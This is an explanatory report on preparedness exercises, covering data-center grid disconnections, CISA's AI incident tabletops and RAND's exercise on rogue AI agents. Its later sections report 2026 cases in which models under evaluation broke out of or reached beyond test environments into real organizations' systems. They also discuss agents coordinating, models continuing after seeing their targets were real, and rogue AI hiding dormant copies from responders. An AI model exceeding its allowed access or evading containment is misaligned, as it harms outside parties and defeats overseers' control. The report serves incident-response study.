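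1. Ask each data center for detailed data, including its UPS settings, when it switches to backup power, and what would make it return.
2. Study which faults could cause many sites to disconnect together.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Test new sites before they enter service.
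5. Find and correct the causes of disconnections after normally cleared faults.
6. Install recorders that capture how the sites respond to real faults.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and data centers.

Most of this is meant to fill in the missing information, and the recorders may be the most useful part. They would show what a site actually does, including anything its owner has forgotten to report. Training clusters also change their demand rapidly in normal operation, and the recordings could help engineers study those swings.

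NERC's recommended test of new sites is weaker. It changes the voltage by at least 10% in each direction, where possible, while the computing equipment is running. In 2024 the voltage fell by 60% to 75%, and most sites left the grid only at the third dip. A data center with a counter set to disconnect it after three dips could easily pass a single 10% test. The grid company would have to learn about the counter from the data it requests under the first action.

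ERCOT's procedure (2026) comes closer to the real problem. It requires owners to run their models through shallow dips, deep dips and high voltage, and to check the model of the UPS converter against real hardware. The hardware check is a form of fault injection on one component, which costs little and puts no customer at risk. But testing a single UPS would miss a counter the owner programmed elsewhere in the building.

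According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), recipients only had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by August 3. They did not have to carry out any of the actions. The data centers in Virginia disconnected again twelve days before the deadline.

### Ride-through rules and the industry's reply

Texas has gone furthest toward binding rules. ERCOT's studies showed that many facilities might disconnect after a fault, and it then proposed a ride-through requirement known as NOGRR282 (Kang, 2025, *Status Update*). The state's utility commission approved the requirement, which took effect in August 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*). It covers voltage, frequency and the return to normal consumption after a disturbance. The return is included because thousands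 of megawatts of load reconnecting at once can disrupt the grid as much as losing that load did.

None of the facilities in ERCOT's four groups had the voltage ride-through capability that the rule calls for. This suggests that the rule addresses the right problem, but removing the risk would mean modifying existing equipment. PJM's David Souder similarly said that requirements have to be in place before a facility connects.

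At the national level, a NERC working group published a draft paper on July 30 that would use the Texas rule as a minimum, with stricter versions where local studies justify them. PJM expected the ride-through requirements to become part of a mandatory standard only in 2027. The first set of standards, which FERC wanted by the end of 2026, covers conditions for connecting to the grid and the data that owners must supply. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

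NERC also had to decide which data centers the standards should cover. Its May draft would have required sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kV or higher, to register. By August it had raised those thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. The change spares smaller companies some paperwork, but small sites with the same setting can still drop a large combined load. Sixty data centers of 40 MW each could take 2,400 MW of demand off the grid, though none would be large enough to register. In the 2022 Texas event, nearly half of the lost demand came from 332 customers that each reduced their use by 10 MW or less.

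The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has objected to parts of this. Its vice president of energy, Aaron Tinjum, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-center equipment and should not "single out one industry". According to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), the coalition asked in Texas for separate treatment of cooling equipment, or possibly an exemption from some of the requirements.

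The complaint about singling out one industry has some support. Oil and gas facilities made up the largest part of the load lost in Texas in 2022, about 420 MW, while ten large electronic loads made up only 162 MW. A rule based on how a facility behaves would be fairer than one based on what it produces. But NERC found that the 1,500 MW lost in Virginia in 2024 came exclusively from data centers, and no other customers are adding demand in such large blocks as quickly.

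The request about cooling is harder to judge. Pumps and chillers run on motors, which respond to a dip differently from computers, so a model should treat them separately, as NERC also recommends. But a complete exemption would be risky. A data center that stays connected but loses its cooling may soon have to shut down its computers, and the grid would lose the demand anyway.

Data centers have a reasonable interest in disconnecting from the grid early. Their backup systems exist to protect the computers, and an owner who stays connected to a failing grid bears the damage alone, while an unstable grid harms everyone. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thought they were disconnecting too early for faults that the grid had cleared normally. PJM had seen the same behavior from wind and solar plants and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Voluntary guidelines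 seem less promising for data centers, because an owner who follows them takes on a risk mainly for the benefit of others.

Cooper argues that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing construction, though he has an interest in the outcome because he runs a company that develops power infrastructure. Texas will soon provide some evidence. Cooper wrote in November that the first facilities built to the state's standard were about to come online.

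### GridEx VIII

NERC also runs GridEx, an exercise held every two years in which utilities and government agencies practice responding to cyber and physical attacks on the grid. Participants adapt a common scenario to their own systems and work through it from their own offices, while senior executives discuss the larger decisions in a separate tabletop exercise. GridEx VIII took place in November 2025, between the second and third Virginia events.

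An exercise of this type can test how people coordinate, which ERCOT's simulation cannot. After a loss like the one in July 2026, a grid operator needs to know whom to call at each data center, whether that person is allowed to delay reconnection, and what happens if 50 sites try to reconnect at once. In its seventh action, NERC asks for the necessary phone lines and procedures, and an exercise would show whether they work.

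Such an exercise would be less reliable for finding a setting such as the dip counter. Utility staff cannot report a rule that exists only in their customers' equipment, so the organizers would need data-center engineers among the players. They would also need a scripted event as specific as "the line has just failed for the third time in 20 seconds". If five engineers from different companies all answered that their sites would now switch to diesel, the players would have found the shared dependency within minutes. A scenario that began with the power already out would skip the dips that trigger the switch.

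## CISA's exercises on attacks against AI systems

In Virginia, the utility and the data-center owners each knew half of why the load disappeared. After an attack on an AI system, even more companies may each know part of the cause, including the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the customer that uses it. In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises to see how such companies and the government would share information.

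### Two exercises in 2024

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies and other governments, led the first exercise on June 13, 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and included more than 50 experts from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and several security companies, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. Foreign governments also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

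Scale AI hosted the second exercise later that year. CISA added companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, and participants tested a draft playbook for handling AI incidents. CISA counted about 150 participants across the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice the size of the first.

CISA's web page on the exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, lists four main objectives. Three mention information sharing, and the other is to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages. None mentions cloud hosts, suppliers or any other dependency, so the evaluators had little reason to record any dependencies the players found.

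### The published scenario

CISA did not at first disclose what incident the players had simulated. It later published the scenario of the first exercise, though not the second. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the water industry's center for sharing security information, the scenario has three modules, each with injects, discussion questions and the outcomes the organizers wanted.

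A Palo Alto Networks executive described the incident as the compromise of a critical AI system. Clayton Romans, then JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now", so it covered attacks that security staff already recognized.

CISA's term for the subject, "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system", was broad. US law defines a cyber incident roughly as an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. For an AI system, that could include stealing the model, tampering with its training data, or taking the system offline. Responding to these incidents requires different people, because the cloud host may be the first to notice a theft, while only the developer may be able to tell that someone has altered the model.

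Publishing the desired outcomes makes the scenario easier for others to reuse, but a facilitator who steers players toward them may overlook an unexpected answer that points to a hidden dependency. Time was also limited, since four hours split equally among three modules leaves less than 80 minutes for each after opening and closing remarks. If 50 people had spoken equally, each would have had less than two minutes per module, which is enough to compare contact lists but not to trace a technical dependency through several companies.

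### Dependencies the players could and could not find

In a hypothetical case, a water utility uses an AI assistant bought from a software vendor. The vendor pays an AI developer for access to the model, and the developer runs the model on rented cloud servers. An attacker steals a login to the developer's cloud account and alters the model, which then gives the utility bad advice.

The cloud company might see an unusual login, and the developer might see a change in the model's files. The utility sees only the bad advice and may not know whose model the vendor uses. If all four companies take part, a good facilitator can get them to work out the chain by asking each in turn whom it would warn. The second exercise was better suited to this than the first because it included companies in the utility's position.

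The list of organizations that CISA named for the first exercise gives a rough idea of what its players could have found:

| Dependency | Could the players have found it? |
|---|---|
| A developer needs its cloud host's logs to investigate | Probably, since both kinds of company took part |
| A company does not know which agency to call | Yes, and Romans reported progress on this |
| A customer does not know whose model its vendor uses | More likely in the second exercise |
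| Two vendors' products use the same model | Only if someone compared their suppliers |
| A backup model needs the same login service as the main one | Only if a player already knew |
| A replacement cluster needs scarce chips or more electricity | Unlikely, since CISA named no chip factory or power company |

CISA also mentioned "other leading technology firms" without naming them, so some gaps in the list may not have been gaps in the room.

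The players met in person, so they did not depend on the systems they would use to communicate in a real attack. If the attacker had broken into a cloud company that also provided the players' email, the players might have had no safe way to share what they knew. The organizers could easily test this by putting the teams in separate rooms and forbidding them to use that company's products.

### The playbook

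CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on January 14, 2025, for AI developers, companies that provide AI services and organizations that adopt them. CISA asks them to tell it about incidents and vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could use) in AI systems. It provides one channel for reporting incidents and a separate process for disclosing vulnerabilities.

CISA then combines the reports it receives, checks and analyzes them, removes identifying information and adds information from other sources. It uses the results to decide on defensive measures. It may also share the information with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. Traffic Light Protocol labels set how widely each recipient may share it.

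All of this is voluntary. A company can ignore the playbook without penalty, although laws or its contracts may require it to report an incident.

In principle, a central collector of reports could find dependencies that no single company can see. If two utilities separately report bad advice from products that use the same model, CISA could notice the common cause. But it would usually need at least two reports. If an attack affects *n* companies and each reports it with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

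P(at least two reports) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ − *nr*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Chance that each company reports | 5 companies affected | 10 companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 26% |
| 30% | 47% | 85% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% |

The reports also have to name the shared part. The utility in the invented case could not name the model. If ten companies are affected and each has a 30% chance of reporting, CISA has an 85% chance of getting at least two reports. If only half of the reports identify the model, the chance of getting at least two that do is 46%.

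One report from the cloud host or the model's developer might be enough to reveal a shared dependency, because those companies know who their customers are. CISA would therefore probably learn more about shared dependencies by persuading a few large suppliers to report than by recruiting many of their customers. But a supplier has more to lose by reporting than a customer does, because its customers may learn from the report that it caused their problem.

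Removing names from a warning makes it easier for companies to be candid. But if CISA removes the name of the model or cloud host along with the victim's, the warning is less useful because other customers cannot tell that they depend on the same model or host.

Companies also worry about legal risk. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in July 2026 that a 2015 law's core protections for sharing information were authorized only through September 30, 2026. Without them, a company's lawyers would have more reason to advise against reporting voluntarily.

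### No third exercise

CISA does not appear to have held a third exercise in the series. It promised in January 2025 to update the playbook regularly, but in September 2025 its page on the exercises still described the playbook as a future document. CISA may just have neglected the page, but this does not suggest an active program.

Other parts of the government have since held exercises on related subjects. In January 2026, Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, gathered more than 60 officials to discuss faster and larger attacks on federal agencies. He concluded that agencies could no longer rely on emails, phone calls and PDF files to respond to massive incidents, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*.

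The Army held an AI exercise at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, with 14 executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which carries the Army's own account, says the aim was to identify existing AI tools that could help the defenders. That aim differs from CISA's, and executives asked which products the Army could use have little reason to discuss what their own products depend on.

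CISA's next tabletop program may be more useful for finding dependencies, though it is not specifically about AI. In October 2026, acting director Nick Andersen said the agency was about to launch exercises under its CI Fortify initiative, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. CISA wants infrastructure operators to work out whether they could isolate compromised systems and restore their most important services. An operator who plans to cut off a system has to ask what else would stop working, which could easily include an AI model or cloud service.

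### The playbook and real incidents

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the playbook in a real incident. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of outside organizations of harmful or unexpected activity by its models, including an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes notices sent directly to the affected organizations and does not mention the playbook. OpenAI may also have reported to CISA privately.

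OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organizations it notifies, so one victim may not know who the others are. A central collector such as CISA could compare their experiences. But some of the activity fits poorly into a process designed for attacks on AI systems. For example, OpenAI's models used public wiki pages as message boards, which could leave the website's owner with pages to clean up even if nobody had attacked an AI system or broken into anything.

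On November 30, 2026, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI tools to automate their work, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA gave no count and did not name the federal agencies affected. These incidents were not necessarily attacks on AI systems, so they are weak evidence about whether the playbook works.

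The alert urged organizations to practice their response plans and decide in advance who is authorized to contain an attack. In the same article, an executive at the security company Elastic cited the company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells defensive software, so it benefits if the problem looks urgent. But if the figure is roughly right, a company that starts looking for the right contact after an attack begins will often be too late to stop the first damage.

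### Staff cuts at CISA

Romans told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. This is the most specific benefit on public record, and it depends on those contacts staying in their jobs.

When a contract lapsed in July 2025, the number of contractors from one firm working at CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) fell from more than 100 to 10, according to a person who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. JCDC had few federal employees and relied on contractors to arrange meetings, write memos and manage relations with other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but would not say what those steps were.

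By October 2025 CISA had lost a third of its workforce to buyouts and early retirements, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Its parent department then laid off about 176 more people, many or all of them apparently at CISA. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the agency was still rebuilding in June 2026.

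Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and had not received initial access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, when other agencies did. One unnamed industry source also said that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The first exercise had reportedly helped to solve this problem.

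New organizations have made it harder to know whom to call. In July 2026 the White House started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. CISA takes part on behalf of Homeland Security.

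In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA had no visible role in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). In November, experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

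CISA still works on AI. In October, it and the NSA led the release of voluntary guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test their models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. But a company that finds a flaw in a widely used model now has at least two federal channels for reporting it, and perhaps a third in the task force. A new exercise could show within an hour whether companies and officials agree on which channel to use first.

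### What outsiders can learn

Outsiders can use the scenario to check which problems CISA raised and which it left out. They can also rerun it, as WaterISAC urged its members to do. A water utility that works through the modules with its suppliers may learn more about its own dependencies than it would from a report on what OpenAI and Microsoft said.

But the scenario shows only what the organizers prepared, not which questions the players failed to answer, who disagreed, or whether anyone discovered an unexpected dependency. CISA's announcement of the first exercise quotes ten company executives, who all praise the exercise without naming any gap it revealed. Several of their companies sell security products for AI.

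The playbook is a better clue because CISA says the exercises shaped it. But readers cannot tell whether CISA included a given procedure because players got something wrong or because it had planned to from the start.

CISA has published findings from other exercises. Its after-action report on a different cyber exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), came out in the same year as the AI exercises. As with Europe's chip exercises, there are good reasons to keep some results secret, but CISA could publish the draft playbook that the second exercise tested. Anyone could then compare it with the final version and see what changed after the exercise, without learning which company prompted the change.

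## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

After CISA's exercises on attacks against AI systems, RAND ran one in which AI systems were the attackers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which uncontrolled AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) attack infrastructure around the world. RAND held the runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the report that October.

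### A crisis in two turns

Each run took two hours and had two turns. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. An expert briefed the players at the start of each turn. The players then discussed options their fictional staffs had prepared and recommended what the president should do.

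In the first turn, intelligence and news reports describe a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks have hit other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected countries.

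The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND wrote both turns in advance, so no decision in the first turn would have slowed the agents before the second. Smith and colleagues also do not describe a red cell.

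Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. The mix varied between runs. The third had one official and 11 analysts, and the fourth had only officials. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues mention no players from power companies, cloud companies or the Department of Homeland Security. This probably affected the results. When the players wanted to know which infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

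### Attribution

In every run, the players' first problem was to decide who had attacked. Their preferred responses depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players wanted | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
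| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, at home and abroad | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. If the United States mobilized against China and then learned that rogue agents were responsible, it would urgently need help from a government it had just threatened. The players therefore wanted the U.S. government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly and tell whether it was deliberate or accidental.

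They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever had attacked. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but the label doesn't fit isolating data centers. If a data center turns out not to be compromised, officials will have cut off its customers needlessly.

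The players predictably wanted to know who was behind the attack, since RAND had withheld that information. The conflict between the responses is more informative, and players in all four runs encountered it. But RAND also wrote the staff papers that listed the options, so the players did not come up with all of the choices themselves.

### Infrastructure and advance plans

The players wanted to shut down compromised machines without shutting down everything, but they doubted that the government could do it. Officials do not know which machines are in use, and private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of them. Some players wanted manufacturers to build physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who controlled the software could disable a software switch. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

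Participants also wanted backups for finance, food supply and health care, and a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. Many said the country had neither thought through a response plan nor built the capabilities for one. They disagreed about what to ask of the public in such a plan. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment responders needed.

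Smith and colleagues usually say in how many runs a point came up, which is rare in reports on exercises:

| Point | Runs in which players raised it |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible | 4 |
| Selective shutdown of machines | 4 |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 |
| Cooperation with China against rogue agents | 4 |
| The public's reaction | 2 |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | 1 |

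The last row is the most relevant to hidden dependencies. In all four runs, the players' plans for the second turn relied on coordination with companies and other governments. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to coordinate. The other three apparently didn't notice the problem.

If one group in four typically notices such a dependency, a single run will miss it 75% of the time, and four runs will all miss it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). One success in four is too little data for a reliable estimate, and the notetakers may have missed a remark. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat a short exercise with different people, which RAND designed this one to allow.

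### What is different about an AI attacker

The players recognized several ways rogue agents differ from other attackers, but the script gave them little experience of those differences.

The players expected the agents to have compromised much of the infrastructure that people need. One can infer that the agents might run in the same data center as an ambulance dispatch system, or as the software that engineers would use to isolate the agents. The second case would be a circular dependency like those that delayed repairs at Facebook and AWS.

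*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. People also depend on all of these, though less on robots so far, so nearly any way of depriving the system of them would also harm people. Some of RAND's players suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also destroy electronics used by the responders and the public.

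Two of the players' own proposals conflict in a similar way. In every run, some players wanted to develop AI quickly for cyberdefense. But that work would need large data centers, and the players also wanted to isolate data centers that might be compromised. A real plan would have to reserve some trusted computers for the defenders beforehand.

**Speed.** In the exercise, the agents waited while the players talked. In reality they might not. If their number doubles every *d* hours, then after *t* hours it has grown by a factor of

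2^(*t*/*d*)

If the attack doubles in size once a day, it will grow by only 6% during a two-hour meeting, but it will be 128 times as large after a week. If it doubles every 15 minutes, it will be 256 times as large by the end of the meeting, unless the agents run out of computers first. These rates are invented, and RAND's exercise provides no evidence about the real ones.

Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide how to respond, and he recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidental incidents. But if cloud companies all installed the same circuit-breaker, one false alarm could disconnect them all at once, much as the data centers in Virginia left the grid together.

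**Adaptation.** Unlike a power failure, a hostile AI system might adapt to the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher warns that it might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when the responders relax. This is also an inference rather than a finding of the exercise, because RAND's agents followed a script. The players did ask for research into a rogue agent's motives and how to communicate with it.

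**The cost of a shutdown.** The players knew that their emergency measures would harm the economy, and they asked for estimates of the harm. How long a shutdown can last is as important as how much it costs per day. Officials can end it safely only after they have removed every copy of the agents, so they need

time to remove the agents + time to restart ≤ time to survive

Suppose a hospital has enough diesel for four days, and removing the agents takes ten days. On the fourth day, officials would have to find more diesel, let the hospital lose power, or turn the power back on before all the agents are removed.

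Gruetzemacher argues that better backups would also make officials more willing to order a necessary shutdown. This seems right, though he warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment "for billions", and that number is far too high if he means medical devices.

### The incidents of 2026

RAND's scenario was fictional, but in 2026 several AI developers found that their models had entered other organizations' computers during security tests. OpenAI (2026) announced the first case on July 21. Its models had exploited an unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then entered Hugging Face's systems. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) says OpenAI later reported that agents had coordinated with one another and that the company had missed warning signs.

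The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

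SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* stresses that the two kinds of case are technically different. Models defeated a barrier in the first kind, while the barrier was missing in the second.

### Four developers, one contractor

Irregular's affected customers included OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) said on August 4 that two outside testing partners had reported models going beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. It named Irregular as one of the partners in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Meta confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration had affected a test of its model, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular. Google was last, in September, according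 to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | What its models reached through Irregular's tests | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Systems of three organizations | Its own statement |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A real website | Its own statement, quoted by Willison |
| Meta | Early August | An outside service | Its confirmation to the press |
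| Google | September 18 | Three company systems | Its confirmation to Bloomberg, relayed by Constantin |

At least four developers had models reach outside systems through tests run by this one contractor, and there could be more. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers only to "a few" customers. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether it knew of other cases in early August, when only three were public. Google confirmed its case about six weeks later.

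This was the kind of hidden dependency that the exercises in earlier sections look for. Each developer's assurance that its tests could not harm outsiders depended on a network setting at another company, and the same mistake undermined all four assurances. Someone who read only the headlines might have concluded that four companies had independently lost control of their models.

Irregular says that the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. Anthropic's account supports his view, because its three cases involved three different fictional scenarios. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January,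 in an evaluation built by the same partner. The cases are better described as a common-cause failure than as one incident.

### Why nobody noticed

The incidents were rare enough that casual checks could miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Irregular adds that the suspicious behavior usually came late in a run, and that ordinary monitoring tools help little because the models are supposed to be attacking something.

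It would have been much easier for an engineer to test the connection before the evaluation by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so a working connection would not always be a mistake, but finding one would have made the two companies compare their assumptions. The check would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, where the way out was a flaw nobody knew about.

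Using a second evaluator is only a partial remedy. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, describes Irregular as a company of about 35 people and one of few specialists in such tests. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body and OpenAI's other partner in the August disclosure, also had incidents in its own tests. A developer that split its tests between the two could therefore have had trouble at both.

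Better records might help more. SC Media's commentary suggests that customers ask whether an evaluator could tell them, months later, if their tests had used a faulty configuration. With such records, an evaluator that finds a mistake in one customer's test can quickly identify other tests with the same mistake.

### Comparison with the exercise

RAND's players knew about the attack but could not identify the attacker. In the real cases, neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Anthropic's first three cases dated back as far as April, but the company found them only in July, and it did not find the January case until August.

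Anthropic eventually identified the source from its own transcripts. That supports the players' view that the government would depend on AI companies to attribute an attack. Attribution would be harder if the agents used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer would have no transcripts to search.

The agents' behavior was much less alarming than in the scenario. Anthropic says it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal or trying to copy itself elsewhere. The models were trying to complete the task it had given them. Anthropic also stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of a problem, while RAND's players could not simply have stopped agents spread across the world's computers.

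The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. One kept going, another concluded, despite the evidence, that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. Even so, responders shouldn't assume that an agent will stop once it has evidence that it is doing real damage.

### Does the scenario assume too much?

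Critics can reasonably object that RAND tested a response to something AI systems cannot do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. RAND's own report calls artificial general intelligence hypothetical. RAND set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing similar happened in that period. Planning for the wrong threat also takes time that officials could use to prepare for ordinary cyberattacks.

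The 2026 incidents are a partial reply. The Hugging Face case is the stronger evidence because the models got past a barrier their developer had relied on. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), experts argue that OpenAI may have reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy. That level covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. AISI said its own incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape," according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

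The contractor cases are weaker evidence about capability. Irregular says the real site its customers' models attacked lacked several common protections, and that most leading models could have exploited it. Irregular has an interest in playing down the incidents, but Anthropic also says its models used only basic techniques. The cases do show that a model can harm outsiders by mistake, without any plan to escape.

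None of the incidents comes close to the second turn of RAND's scenario, in which agents survive on computers everywhere and run factories, so the objection is still a good one there. It is much weaker against the first turn, in which officials face a fast attack from an unknown source and do not know what they can safely switch off, because a person using AI tools could cause that problem. The players' requests for selective shutdowns, backups and secure communications would be worth considering even if no AI system ever went rogue.

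### Proposed response plans

In another RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that AI developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly. They also suggested that governments consider making some incident reports mandatory.

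Gruetzemacher's plan says more about what to do after the alarm. It first contains the AI system and then removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. The measures depend on the severity of the incident and on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting control:

| Class | If the system is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches and checkpoints where a person must approve |
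| 1 | Shut down networks and deny the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Shut down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

The plan doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident. Gruetzemacher thinks the response should work even if those steps go badly, but RAND's exercise makes that hard to accept. Officials have to know whether the system is resisting before they can choose a column, and the players' difficulty in the first turn was that they didn't know what they were facing.

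Other proposals focus on getting through the crisis. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) points out that American disaster relief relies on unaffected regions to send help, which may not work if an attack hits every region at once. This is another shared dependency, since many towns may be counting on the same outside crews. The article recommends local stockpiles, manual procedures and the US military's practice of planning four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The backups would add little if they all depended on the same cloud company.

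### The AI companies' own exercises

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan reprinted the story as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

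OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds no details about participants, injects or findings, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the exercises are.

According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating Congress and shaping the laws that might follow. That is sensible for a company to rehearse, but it is unlikely to reveal technical dependencies because the planning starts after the damage is done. It is unclear who at OpenAI would run a more technical exercise. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its team assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

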